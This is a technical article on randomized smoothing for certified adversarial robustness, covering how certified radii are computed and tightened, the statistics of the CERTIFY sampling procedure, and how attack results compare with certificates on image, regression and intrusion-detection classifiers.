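For the interval example at x = 0, the solution is a ≈ 1.14 and b ≈ 2.42, and the radius rises only from 1.10 to 1.13. The measured gradient is already 86% of the maximum, so the classifier looks almost like a half-space from that point. At x = 1.5, the middle of the interval, the gradient is zero and pA is 0.617, and the radius rises from 0.30 to 0.74. Mohapatra and colleagues also find that the certified region grows most, proportionally, when pA is low.

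A zero gradient increases the radius only this much because, as Levine and colleagues explain, B can cancel the gradient with just two regions on opposite sides of the input. Each region then holds half of B's probability, so the radius is at most what pA alone would certify if B were half as likely. They prove that no larger radius follows from pA and the size of the gradient. On image networks, both papers report only marginal gains in the ℓ2 radius.

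The gradient helps more with other kinds of perturbation because it also has a direction. The certified region extends farther on the side where pA rises, so it is no longer a ball. When the gradient is maximal, the base classifier must be a half-space, and the certificate covers everything up to its boundary. The certified region is then infinitely large, but the ℓ2 radius is still R, the distance to the boundary.

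On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Mohapatra and colleagues report significant gains for ℓ1 perturbations, measured by the sum of the absolute changes, and for perturbations of only the red channel. Their ℓ1 results were still worse than those of methods that smooth with uniform noise, but those methods do poorly under the ℓ2 norm. Estimating the whole gradient would take about 10 billion noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image and nearly a trillion of an ImageNet image, so they estimate only the norms that the formulas need, which takes far fewer copies.

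In principle, further derivatives could remove the remaining slack. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that when a classifier is smoothed with normal noise, all the derivatives of its probabilities at one input determine those probabilities everywhere. Knowing all the derivatives exactly would therefore give the exact region in which A keeps more than half of the vote. In the interval example, it would show that pA never falls below 0.617. However, estimating even the first derivative takes so much computation that this is probably far from a practical method.

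### Certificates at neighbouring inputs

If the certified balls around two inputs overlap, the smoothed classifier must return the same class throughout both. This fact alone removes all the slack in the interval example. The table lists four certificates.

| Input | Certified radius | Range covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | −1.10 to 1.10 |
| 1.3 | 0.32 | 0.98 to 1.62 |
| 1.7 | 0.32 | 1.38 to 2.02 |
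| 3 | 1.10 | 1.90 to 4.10 |

Each range overlaps the next, so the prediction is constant from −1.10 to 4.10. The certified radius is at least 0.30 everywhere on the line, so more certificates can extend the range without limit in both directions.

In many dimensions, the certified balls would have to cover the space around the input in every direction. *Double Bubble, Toil and Trouble* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2022) notes that the number of balls needed grows exponentially with the dimension, so it uses at most two extra balls. Its simplest method searches for a neighbouring input whose certified ball contains the whole ball around the original. The paper also uses the limits on pixel values, since the nearest uncovered point may not be a valid image.

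Their methods enlarged the radius by about 5% on average for more than 80% of the images in Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. The search increased the time per image on this dataset from 0.12 seconds for the ordinary certificate to between 1.1 and 8 seconds for the variants.

Part of this gain may come from using estimated probabilities. With exact probabilities, a single neighbouring ball cannot improve on R. The certified radius can grow by at most the distance between the two inputs, because Φ⁻¹(pA) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, so in the direction away from the neighbour, its ball reaches no farther than R beyond the original input. With estimates, a search may find a neighbour whose estimated probability happens to be too high. Two balls together, or one ball and the limits on pixel values, can improve on R even with exact probabilities. The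 5% average covers the best result from all the variants, so it doesn't show how much of the gain would remain with exact probabilities.

### A base classifier with a limited slope

The half-space classifier in the proof switches abruptly from A to B, which a network with smoothly varying scores can't do. Delattre and colleagues use this to derive a larger radius. They let the base classifier return a score between 0 and 1 for each class, and define pA as the average score for A over the noise. If the score for A has Lipschitz constant L, it needs a distance of at least 1/L to fall from 1 to 0. In the worst case, the score then falls linearly over a distance of 1/L instead of switching abruptly.

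The input must therefore be farther from the middle of the ramp than from a sharp boundary to have the same average score. Delattre and colleagues use L = 4 and σ = 0.12 as an illustration, which makes the ramp 0.25 wide, about twice the standard deviation of the noise. At pA = 0.8, the ramp increases the radius from the ordinary 0.101 to 0.119, or by about 18%. The gain disappears as pA approaches 1. It is also small when the noise is much wider than the ramp, because averaging over the noise then gives almost the same score for a ramp as for a sharp boundary.

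Delattre and colleagues also applied the formula to LiResNet, the network with a small Lipschitz constant, on CIFAR-10. The resulting accuracy curve was closer to the accuracy under attack than the ordinary certified accuracy was. However, the curve is an approximation, not a guarantee, because it relies on Lipschitz constants found by search and uses the slope of the smoothed score only at the input. A proof would need to bound that slope over the whole surrounding region.

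Other recent work extends smoothing to more kinds of attack without enlarging the certified radius. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) certifies predictions against adversaries who can also alter the training data, but its proofs still use only the class probabilities.

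## Sampling the smoothed classifier: a one-sided confidence statement

The radius σΦ⁻¹(pA) depends on pA, the probability that the base classifier returns class A under noise. Users can't compute pA exactly for a neural network, so they run the network on many noisy copies of the input and count how often it returns A. The observed share may exceed pA by chance, which would make the radius too large. Cohen and colleagues therefore replace pA with a lower confidence bound, which shrinks the radius but still leaves a small probability of a false certificate.

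### The CERTIFY procedure

Their procedure, CERTIFY, takes an input, a noise level σ, two sample sizes n₀ and n, and an error allowance α.

1. Run the base classifier on n₀ noisy copies of the input and take the most frequent class as A.
2. Run it on n fresh noisy copies and count how many of them return A.
3. From this count, compute a lower bound on pA that exceeds the real pA with probability at most α.
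4. If the bound is above one half, return A and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain, which means returning neither a class nor a radius.

Cohen and colleagues normally used n₀ = 100, n = 100,000 and α = 0.001. On one graphics card, certification took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image.

Step 2 uses fresh copies because the most frequent class in a sample tends to be one whose count came out high by luck. Suppose two classes are almost equally likely, and each has a chance of up to α of getting a misleadingly high count. If we used the same sample to choose the class and to count it, either class could cause a false certificate, and the total chance would be close to 2α.

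Step 3 uses a lower bound that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. For any candidate value p of pA, one can calculate the chance of a count at least as high as the observed one. If that chance is α or less, p is too low to plausibly explain the count. The Clopper–Pearson lower bound is the value above which p becomes plausible. The table shows the bound and the radius for α = 0.001 when 95% of the noisy copies return A.

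| Noisy copies | Lower bound on pA | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.845 | 1.01σ |
| 1,000 | 0.925 | 1.44σ |
| 10,000 | 0.943 | 1.58σ |
| 100,000 | 0.948 | 1.62σ |
| No limit | 0.950 | 1.64σ |

### What the 99.9% refers to

Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any fixed input, with probability at least 1 − α over the noise draws, CERTIFY either abstains or returns a class A and a radius R such that the smoothed classifier returns A for every perturbation smaller than R.

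The probability describes the procedure before it runs, not the chance that a particular radius is true once CERTIFY has returned it. For example, if two classes are almost equally likely at an input and the base classifier has a flat boundary, the true radius is nearly zero and CERTIFY will abstain in at least 99.9% of runs. In the rare runs that return a radius, it is almost always false. In *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, Voráček (2024) likewise notes that confidence intervals guarantee nothing about an individual estimate once it has been computed.

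For most inputs, the chance of a false certificate is well below α. Overestimating pA produces a false radius only if the true radius is close to the worst case the formula assumes. In the earlier example of a base classifier that returns B only between 1 and 2, the smoothed classifier with σ = 1 returns A everywhere, so any radius CERTIFY returns for A is true, even if it comes from an overestimate of pA.

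The certified radius is smaller than the true radius for two reasons. The bound on pA is deliberately low, and the formula assumes a flat boundary. Using the raw share of 95% in place of the bound would remove only the first reason.

Sampling doesn't provide an upper bound on the true radius. If 950 of 1,000 noisy copies return A, pA is below about 0.969 with 99.9% confidence. With two classes, the formula could then certify at most about 1.86σ for this input, however many copies we draw, but the true radius could still be infinite. Bounding it from above requires finding a perturbation that changes the prediction.

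Finally, α is not the probability of an error beyond R. How often the prediction changes there depends on the classifier and on how the perturbations are chosen, and CERTIFY measures neither.

### Abstention

An abstention is not evidence that the input is vulnerable. The first sample may have picked the wrong class, or pA may be only slightly above one half. CERTIFY also abstains in nearly every run when A is the most likely class but has probability below one half. If A has probability 0.4 and 60 other classes have 0.01 each, the formula with both pA and pB gives a radius of 1.04σ. CERTIFY can't certify this radius because it allows for a single rival class holding all of the remaining 0.6.

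For ordinary predictions, Cohen and colleagues use a faster procedure called PREDICT. It draws perhaps 100 noisy copies of the input and abstains if the top class's lead over the runner-up could plausibly be due to chance. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. With 100 copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds and accuracy was 65%.

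The certificate covers the ideal smoothed classifier, which always returns the most likely class, but users see only the output of PREDICT. Cohen and colleagues warn that an adversary can make PREDICT abstain at a high rate without leaving the certified radius. Suppose there are two classes, the certified radius is σ, and the base classifier is the worst case that the proof allows. A perturbation of size 0.9σ reduces A's share of the vote to Φ(0.1) ≈ 54%. With 100 copies and α = 0.001, PREDICT needs 67 votes for one class, so it abstains about 99% of the time. The certificate still holds because A remains the most likely class.

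### A limit on the radius, even for a constant classifier

The best possible result is that all n copies return A. If pA = p, the chance of this is pⁿ, which exceeds α only when p is above α^(1/n). The lower bound is therefore α^(1/n), and CERTIFY can never return a radius larger than

σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

The table gives this limit for α = 0.001.

| Noisy copies | Largest possible radius | With σ = 0.25 |
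|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 0.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ | 1.09 |

The limit applies even to a constant classifier, because the proof has to assume that another class with a tiny probability occupies everything beyond a flat boundary.

The largest certifiable radius grows very slowly with the number of copies. Certifying a radius of 4σ takes about 218,000 copies, 5σ about 24 million and 6σ about 7 billion. At 15 seconds per 100,000 copies, certifying 6σ for one CIFAR-10 image would take 12 days. Accepting a higher risk of error hardly helps. With 100,000 copies, raising α from 0.001 to 0.05 increases the largest certifiable radius only from 3.81σ to 4.01σ.

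This limit explains why the curve in nearly every published plot of certified accuracy for randomized smoothing, after falling gradually as the radius grows, drops to zero in a single step. All images whose noisy copies received unanimous votes have the same certified radius, equal to the limit, so they all stop counting at the same point. The height of the step is the share of test images with unanimous and correct votes. The step does not reflect a change in the classifier's behavior at that radius, and a larger sample would move it to the right.

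The limit can also affect which noise level looks best. Among the noise levels Cohen and colleagues tried on ImageNet, σ = 0.5 gave the highest certified accuracy (37%) at radius 1. With 100,000 copies, σ = 0.25 would have scored zero at that radius even if its classifier had been perfectly robust.

### How much of the slack comes from sampling

In *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*, Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024) certified the networks of Cohen and colleagues using different numbers of noisy copies of each input. The table shows the average certified radius for σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001.

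| Noisy copies | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.119 | 0.148 |
| 100 | 0.276 | 0.326 |
| 1,000 | 0.430 | 0.602 |
| 10,000 | 0.501 | 0.734 |

The networks are the same in every row, so the differences come from sampling alone. Going from 10,000 copies to 100 cuts the average radius by 45% on CIFAR-10 and by 56% on ImageNet. (Their version of the procedure picks and counts the class on the same sample, which weakens the guarantee a little but should barely affect these averages.)

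Seferis and colleagues also estimate how much sampling reduces the certified radius. For α = 0.001 and pA above 0.8, using n copies instead of an unlimited sample reduces the radius by a fraction of about 5.1/√n. The reduction is about half with 100 copies, 16% with 1,000, 5% with 10,000 and 1.6% with 100,000. At the usual sample size, sampling therefore reduces the radius only slightly for a typical input, and most of the slack must come from the worst-case assumption in the formula. The approximation fails when pA is very close to 1. If all the copies agree, the radius computed from exact probabilities might be just above the limit or infinite, and there is no way to tell which from the sample.

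### Using the whole error allowance

Clopper–Pearson bounds are more conservative than necessary. A sample of n copies has only n + 1 possible counts, and so n + 1 possible bounds. As Voráček explains, this makes the chance of overestimating pA less than α for most values of pA. The chance is zero when pA is above α^(1/n), the largest bound any count can produce.

Voráček's remedy is to draw a random number W uniformly between 0 and 1 and multiply the probability of the observed count by W when calculating how likely a count at least that high was. The chance of overestimating pA is then exactly α, and Voráček proves that no other valid bound based on the count is less conservative. The gain is usually small, however. When all n copies agree, the bound rises from α^(1/n) to (α/W)^(1/n). With 100,000 copies, the radius goes from 3.81σ to 3.84σ for W = 0.5 and to only 4.07σ for W = 0.01, so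 the step in the plot becomes a steep slope.

The guarantee also depends on fixing the sample size in advance. Someone who runs CERTIFY, dislikes the result and tries again has two chances of a false certificate, and after m attempts the chance of at least one can approach mα. Voráček avoids this problem with confidence sequences, which give a bound after every new copy. The chance that any of these bounds is wrong stays below α, so the user can stop sampling at any time.

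One way to build such a sequence is to update the bound only after 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on copies, and to divide the allowance among the updates. Update number k gets α/(k(k + 1)), and these shares never total more than α, however long the sampling continues. Another way is to imagine, for each candidate value of pA, a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets on each result at odds that would be fair if the candidate were correct. In a fair game, the chance of ever turning one unit into 1/α units is at most α, so the procedure rejects every candidate for which the gambler's money has reached that amount.

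Most users only need to know whether an input reaches a particular radius, and this often takes far fewer than 100,000 copies. For a CIFAR-10 network with σ = 1, the betting method needed an average of 531 copies at radius 0.5, 2,169 at radius 1.25 and 2,130 at radius 2. An earlier adaptive method needed 1,976, 3,593 and 4,623 at the same radii. The savings vary between networks. For a retrained network, the betting method needed 2,206 copies at radius 0.5. Using fewer copies does not change the slack from the worst-case assumption.

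### Errors over many inputs

The allowance α applies to each input separately, so false certificates can accumulate. With α = 0.001, certifying CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images can produce up to 10 false certificates on average.

False certificates have little effect on published accuracy figures. On average, they can raise the measured certified accuracy by at most α, or 0.1 percentage points. Because of this possible error, Cohen and colleagues call their figures "approximate certified accuracy". They also derive a lower bound on the real certified accuracy that holds with high probability, but leave it out of their main results because the difference is negligible when α is small.

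If every certificate in a test set has to be true at once, the inputs must share the allowed error probability. For 10,000 images and an overall confidence of 99.9%, each image gets α = 10⁻⁷. With 100,000 copies per image, this lowers the largest possible radius only slightly, from 3.81σ to 3.60σ.

### Errors over many classes

CERTIFY needs only one confidence bound because it sets pB to 1 − pA. Estimating pB separately can give a larger radius, but then more bounds can fail. The obvious way to control this is to bound every class's probability and allow each bound to fail with probability α divided by the number of classes. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes and α = 0.001, that is 10⁻⁶ per class.

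Delattre and colleagues reduce the number of bounds by grouping classes. They use a preliminary sample to identify the top class and the runner-up, and put all other classes into one pool. As long as the pool has more votes than the runner-up, they move its most frequent class into a group of its own. They then use a fresh sample to compute a lower bound for the top class and an upper bound for every other group, and take the largest upper bound as the bound on pB. This is also valid for classes in the pool, since no class can be more likely than the group that contains it.

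Suppose the first 100 votes are 60 for A, 15 for B, 12 for C and 13 spread over other classes. The pool starts with 25 votes, more than B has, so C gets its own group and the pool keeps 13. Each of the four groups now gets an allowance of α/4. If the votes on 10,000 fresh copies have the same proportions, the three methods give the following radii for α = 0.001.

| Method | Allowance per bound | Certified radius |
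|---|---|---|
| CERTIFY, with pB = 1 − pA | 0.001 | 0.21σ |
| Separate bounds for 1,000 classes | 0.000001 | 0.58σ |
| Four groups | 0.00025 | 0.60σ |

Nearly all of the gain in this example comes from estimating pB rather than from grouping. CERTIFY does better when the votes are nearly unanimous, because it uses its whole allowance on pA. With 100,000 unanimous copies, its radius is 3.81σ, compared with 3.77σ for three groups and 3.64σ for 1,000 separate classes. Delattre and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Separate bounds did better with strong noise, CERTIFY's single bound did better with weak noise, and grouping, which typically needed three to five groups, came close to the better of the two.

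Researchers disagree about whether even three groups are necessary. Voráček divides α between only two bounds, a lower bound for the top class and an upper bound for the other class with the most votes. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 1, this raised the average certified radius from 0.50 to 0.61. Delattre and colleagues call this division erroneous and cite a counterexample in which several confidence intervals fail to hold simultaneously.

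Voráček argues that the second most frequent class in the sample has at least as many votes as the real runner-up. Its upper bound is therefore at least as high as the one from the runner-up's own votes, which fails with probability at most α/2. This reasoning appears sound if a separate sample has already fixed the top class, as in CERTIFY. The certificate then needs a valid bound only for the most likely rival, whereas the counterexample concerns intervals that must all hold at once. If the same sample also picks the top class, the argument doesn't cover the extra chance of error from that choice.

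### Guarantees on average over inputs

CERTIFY's guarantee holds for each input separately, including inputs that an adversary selects. Zargarbashi and colleagues give up this property to save computation. Their proxy certificate uses a single noisy copy of the input and approves the prediction if the network's score for it is above a threshold. It guarantees that, on average over future inputs, an adversary can get a changed prediction approved at most 5% of the time.

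To set the threshold, they take 200 to 500 unlabelled inputs from the same source as the future inputs and run the full smoothing certificate on each. An approval counts as an error if the full certificate fails, and the threshold must be high enough to keep errors rare. Since an adversary can perturb an input to make approval more likely, the error rate on unperturbed inputs must stay below a target stricter than 5%. This target is Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ), which follows from the same half-space argument as the smoothing certificate.

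The table compares the two kinds of certificate on ImageNet for σ = 0.5. All figures are percentages of images.

| Radius | Smoothing, certified | Smoothing, certified and correct | Proxy, approved | Proxy, approved and correct | Proxy errors | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 70.06 | 56.08 | 56.11 | 48.53 | 2.29 | 2.7 |
| 0.25 | 64.91 | 53.61 | 46.29 | 41.70 | 1.25 | 1.6 |
| 0.50 | 54.65 | 47.62 | 29.01 | 28.04 | 0.26 | 0.41 |

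At radius 0.14, the proxy replaces 1,950 evaluations of the network with one. Including the 50 evaluations that determine the predicted class, the total falls from 2,000 to 51. Users can also run the full certificate whenever the proxy rejects an input, which brings the share of approved images to 72.35%, with an average of 829 evaluations.

That share is higher than smoothing achieves alone by 2.29 percentage points, which is exactly the proxy's error rate. Every approval that smoothing didn't confirm therefore seems to have been counted as an error. Smoothing fails to certify many robust inputs, so some of these approvals were probably justified.

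The proxy quickly becomes less effective at larger radii because the target error rate becomes so strict. At radius 0.75, the target is 0.08%. The calibration rule adds one imaginary error as a safety margin, so even zero errors on 500 inputs gives an estimated error rate of 1/501, or 0.2%. No threshold can meet the target, so the proxy cannot approve any inputs, and the paper reports no proxy results at that radius for this network.

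The guarantee limits the average error rate, so errors can be concentrated in one class. If a rare class makes up 1% of inputs, the proxy could wrongly approve every one of them and still meet the 5% limit. The 5% is also a share of all inputs, not just approved ones. At radius 0.50, where the proxy approves 29% of images, errors on 5% of all images would make about one approval in six wrong, although the measured rate was much lower. The guarantee also averages over possible calibration sets, so the error rate with a particular set can exceed 5%. In one experiment with a larger network, the measured rate was 5.79%. The guarantee no longer applies if future inputs come from a different source, such as an adversary who chooses which images to submit.

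### No errors in 1,000 tests

Perfect observed accuracy also supports only a one-sided statement. Suppose a tester draws 1,000 inputs independently, perturbs each one by a fixed method and sees no errors. If the real error rate under that method is q, the chance of such a result is (1 − q)¹⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.3%.

A tester who sees no errors in 1,000 tests can be 95% confident that the error rate is at most 0.3%. The calculation is the same as for CERTIFY with unanimous votes, except that it bounds the error rate from above instead of bounding pA from below. For n tests without an error, the 95% bound is approximately 3/n, so showing that the error rate is below one in a million takes about three million such tests. The true rate may be anywhere from zero to the bound.

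CERTIFY can turn its count into a statement about every perturbation below a certain size because the smoothing theorem relates the vote at one input to the votes at nearby inputs. An ordinary test of a classifier has no such theorem, so its 0.3% bound applies only to inputs from the same source and perturbations chosen by the same method. If the tester had perturbed a single image 1,000 times, the bound would apply only to that image.

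For the linear classifier in 784 dimensions, random noise at five times the true radius flipped about one prediction in 100 million. The 0.3% bound would be about 300,000 times higher than that error rate, but still far below the 100% error rate an adversary could cause.

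## Tests beyond the certified radius: what attacks found

Random tests miss most harmful perturbations, so researchers test classifiers beyond a certified radius R with attacks, which search for such perturbations. If the smallest harmful perturbation an attack finds has size 3R, a correct certificate understates the true radius by a factor of at most 3.

### Two measurements on smoothed ImageNet classifiers

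Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.25, using images that it classified correctly and for which CERTIFY had returned a radius R, this time with α = 0.01. For each image, they followed the gradient of the network's loss, averaged over 1,000 noisy copies, to look for a perturbation that changed the smoothed prediction. They found one within 1.5R for 17% of the images and within 2R for 53%.

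The true radius is therefore less than 2R for at least 53% of these images. For the other 47%, the attack gives no upper limit. If the base classifier had been linear, a perfect attack would have succeeded just beyond R on every image.

The attack probably missed some smaller perturbations that would have changed the prediction. It tried to raise the network's average loss, which Cohen and colleagues acknowledge is a different goal from making another class win the vote. The search's steps could also add up to at most 2.0. With the usual 100,000 noisy copies, 2R can be as large as 1.96, so for images with the largest radii, the search could reach a distance of 2R only by following an almost straight path.

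Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022), in *Randomized Smoothing Under Attack*, report a much larger gap, though the two experiments differed in several ways. On 200 random ImageNet images, the average perturbation their attacks found was at least 30 times the certified radius.

| | Cohen and colleagues | Maho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker could use | The network's gradients | Only the returned class, for up to 2,000 queries |
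| Noise level σ | 0.25 | 0.05, 0.15 and 0.25 |
| Result | Share of images with a changed prediction | Average size of the perturbations found |
| Compared with | Each image's own radius | Certified radii across the set |

The attacker's access to the model probably matters most. A gradient shows which direction changes the scores fastest. An attacker who sees only the returned class has to estimate that direction from many queries, and 2,000 queries are few for an image with about 150,000 pixel values. Such an attack often ends with a large perturbation even when a much smaller one exists.

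The noise level also affects the ratio, because the certified radius for a given vote is proportional to σ. With σ = 0.05 and 1,000 noisy copies, the radius can't exceed 0.12, while σ = 0.25 and 100,000 copies allow up to 0.95. If the attacks found perturbations of the same size in both cases, the difference between these limits alone would change the ratio almost eightfold.

The number of noisy copies affects both parts of the ratio. Using fewer copies lowers the certified radius, and Maho and colleagues found that it also made their attacks less effective. All three attacks search for the boundary between classes, but with few copies the vote near the boundary can change each time. The true radius of the ideal smoothed classifier doesn't depend on the number of copies, so some of the factor of 30 comes from small samples and less effective attacks.

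An average can obscure large differences between images. In an invented example, ten images each have a certified radius R of 0.1, and an attack finds perturbations of size 0.2 for six of them and 7.2 for the other four. The average is 3.0, which is 30 times the certified radius, yet the attack succeeded within 2R on 60% of the images. Both published results could therefore hold for the same set of images.

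Cohen and colleagues' result is better evidence about the true radius because they found adversarial perturbations within 2R for over half of their images. A weaker attack's failure to find such perturbations would not show that they don't exist. Maho and colleagues' result is more relevant to a system whose attackers can only submit images and see the answers.

Maho and colleagues also found that a larger certified radius didn't always mean more resistance to attack. They compared an ordinary network at σ = 0.15 with a network retrained on noisy images at σ = 0.25. Smoothing lowered both networks' accuracy by about 12 percentage points. The retrained network had larger certified radii, but the attacks needed perturbations of about the same size to fool either network. Against one of the three attacks, the retrained network did worse than the ordinary network without smoothing.

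For one image, Maho and colleagues followed a straight line towards an adversarial example for the base network. The smoothed prediction changed about 4.0 farther along the line than the base network's, which is more than four times the largest radius that 100,000 noisy copies can certify at σ = 0.25. Smoothing can have this effect when the noise reaches past a narrow region of the wrong class, as in the earlier example of an interval on a line. The smoothed classifier's boundary may be closer in another direction, because this line led to an adversarial example for the base network.

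### Eighteen images missing from an average

Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, measured the gap for a network that returns a number instead of a class. The network estimates the rotation angle of an MNIST digit, and the smoothed version averages its estimates over many noisy copies of the image. Their certificate guarantees that the smoothed estimate moves by at most 10 degrees within a radius they calculate from the mean and variance of the estimates and the size of the gradient.

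Zhang and Frank ran a gradient attack on 100 images with σ = 0.5. For 82 images, it found a perturbation that moved the estimate by more than 10 degrees. The attack radius averaged 3.41 times the certified radius, with a median of 3.48. For the other 18 images, which they left out of the average, the attack found no such perturbation up to size 5.0, the largest it tried.

Leaving out these 18 images lowers the mean ratio from at least 7 to 3.4. The average certified radius was 0.156 over all 100 images and 0.146 over the other 82, so it must have been about 0.20 over these 18. Their attack radii were at least 5.0, which is at least about 25 times that average. Including them would change the median ratio much less, so the median is the better summary.

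It's not clear why these 18 images are so different. On the other 82, the average attack radius was 0.50, a tenth of the largest size tried. The network may be far more stable on the 18, or the attack may have got stuck. More attacks from different starting points could help show which.

Zhang and Frank call their result comparable to classification, where they say, citing Cohen and colleagues, that true robustness often exceeds the certified bound by a factor of two or more. But in Cohen and colleagues' experiment, the factor was below two for at least 53% of the images. The two results also measure different things. The regression ratio depends on the chosen limit of 10 degrees, since a different limit would change both the certified radius and the attack radius, whereas a classifier's radius depends only on where the predicted class changes.

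### Different denominators and different norms

A gap between two percentages can be misleading if they describe different groups of inputs or different perturbations. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) provides an example. The classifiers are eight-billion-parameter language models that read a description of network traffic and decide whether it is normal or a type of attack. Li adds noise only to features that a remote attacker can control directly, such as packet counts and port numbers, and the certificate covers only changes to those features.

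Li reports that the smoothed classifiers stayed correct on 91.4% to 100% of traffic samples under attack, while certified accuracy was 59.4% to 81.7%, with gaps of 17 to 32 percentage points. However, the accuracy under attack counts only samples that the classifier got right before the attack, while certified accuracy counts all samples. The attack could also change each controllable feature by up to 0.05 or 0.15 (an ℓ∞ limit), while the certified accuracy is for an ℓ2 radius of the same numerical value.

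Li points out both mismatches, and other figures in the paper allow a rough correction. Without an attack, the smoothed classifier was right on 79% of the CIC-IDS-2018 samples and 88% of the HIKARI-2021 samples. Multiplying the reported robustness by these figures converts it to an approximate share of all samples. For the norms, changing 14 features by 0.05 each gives an ℓ2 size of 0.05 × √14 ≈ 0.19, and changing 25 features by the same amount gives 0.25. Li also reports certified accuracy at these radii. The table gives percentages.

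| Data set and ℓ∞ size | Robustness, as reported | Certified accuracy, as reported | Correct under attack, of all samples | Certified for the same ℓ∞ size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2018, 0.05 | 91.4 | 67.5 | about 72 | 55.0 |
| CIC-IDS-2018, 0.15 | 91.4 | 59.4 | about 72 | 0 |
| HIKARI-2021, 0.05 | 98.4 | 81.7 | about 87 | 65.0 |
| HIKARI-2021, 0.15 | 100.0 | 70.0 | about 88 | 0 |

Correcting the denominator to include all samples shrinks the gaps to between 5 and 18 points. Correcting for the mismatched norms as well widens them again, to about 17 and 22 points at size 0.05. At size 0.15, the certificate would need an ℓ2 radius of 0.56 or 0.75, but 200 noisy copies at σ = 0.25 can't certify a radius above 0.46. The certified accuracy is therefore zero, although the attack found few errors.

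The small number of noisy copies used for certification, to which Li attributes the large gap, can explain only a small part of it. Going from 200 copies to 1,000 raised certified accuracy at radius 0.05 by 1.2 points on average and by at most 4.1. A weak attack is a more likely explanation. Li calculated the perturbations against a model based on decision trees and then applied them to the language models. An attack aimed at the language models themselves would probably have found more errors. Converting between norms also widens the gap, because the ℓ2 ball that contains all the permitted changes also contains many others.

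Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, also combine ℓ2 certificates with ℓ∞ attacks. Their image classifier, HyCAS, has layers with limited slopes and adds random noise inside the network. They report that HyCAS improves on earlier methods by up to about 7.3% in certified accuracy, on chest X-rays, and by up to about 3.1% in accuracy under attack, on another medical data set. Neither figure measures the gap between certified and true robustness.

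The ℓ2 certificates imply little about ℓ∞ attacks on these images. A change of 8/255 to every value in a CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 size of about 1.74. HyCAS's certified accuracy is at most 23.4% at ℓ2 radius 1.5 and 12.5% at radius 2.0, so its certificates would cover all ℓ∞ changes of 8/255 for between 12.5% and 23.4% of the images. For ImageNet images of 224 by 224 pixels, even an ℓ2 radius of 2.0 covers ℓ∞ changes only up to about 1.3/255. If HyCAS stays accurate under larger ℓ∞ attacks, much of the gap between that accuracy and its certified accuracy may come from the change of norm.

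### What a failed attack shows

Accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so a weak attack makes a certificate look more conservative than it is. Suppose a classifier has a certified accuracy of 50%, and one attack reduces its accuracy to 80%. Up to 30% of the inputs could then be robust but uncertified. If a stronger attack reduces the same classifier's accuracy to 60%, that figure falls to at most 10%.

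If the search misses the worst perturbation, the attack radius is larger than the true radius. Zhang and Frank's ratio of 3.4 is therefore more likely to overstate the slack for the 82 images than to understate it. They get the direction of this error wrong when they write that missing the worst perturbation may make their attack radius underestimate the true radius.

Perturbations that an attack misses can substantially inflate accuracy under attack. In the exact MNIST results of Tjeng and colleagues, accuracy under attack at size 0.4 was 23 percentage points higher than certified accuracy, and missed perturbations accounted for almost ten of those points.

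Running several attacks gives a tighter upper bound. For each input, testers can keep the smallest harmful perturbation any attack found, and count the input as surviving only if every attack failed. Adding another attack can lower the measured accuracy but never raise it. The result is still an upper bound, because all the attacks may share a weakness.

Cohen and colleagues cite several papers that broke defences which had looked strong. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner circumvented defences that made gradients useless to an attacker. These defences stopped standard gradient attacks from finding adversarial examples but did not eliminate the examples.

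A certificate that proved almost nothing about such a network would have looked extremely conservative until the stronger attacks showed that much of the network's apparent robustness didn't exist.

Random defences can mislead attackers in a similar way. Dhar and colleagues note that attackers have often defeated defences based on random noise by averaging over the noise. Maho and colleagues found that using fewer noisy copies makes a smoothed classifier harder to attack. The randomness hindered the three attacks they tried, but an attacker who repeats queries and averages the answers might get around much of it. Averaging can't defeat the certificate for the ideal smoothed classifier, because that certificate doesn't depend on confusing the attacker.

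### Failures inside the certified radius

If an attack finds even one perturbation smaller than the certified radius that changes the prediction, the certificate is false. The cause could be an unlucky sample, a rounding error, a bug or a mistake in the proof.

A tester attacking a smoothed classifier first has to confirm that the prediction really changed, because each vote is random. Suppose there are two classes and class A gets 48 of 100 votes at the perturbed input. This could easily happen by chance even if A's true probability is slightly above one half. If A gets 4,800 of 10,000 votes, the result is four standard deviations below one half, which is strong evidence that A has lost its majority. The tester should use fresh noise for this check, because the perturbation may have been fitted to the particular noise samples used to find it.

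In Zhang and Frank's experiment, the attack succeeded inside the certified radius on two of the 100 images, at 0.39 and 0.65 times the radius. They attribute this to sampling error. Their 95% confidence level allows up to five false certificates per 100 images on average, although the confidence intervals are only approximate for finite samples.

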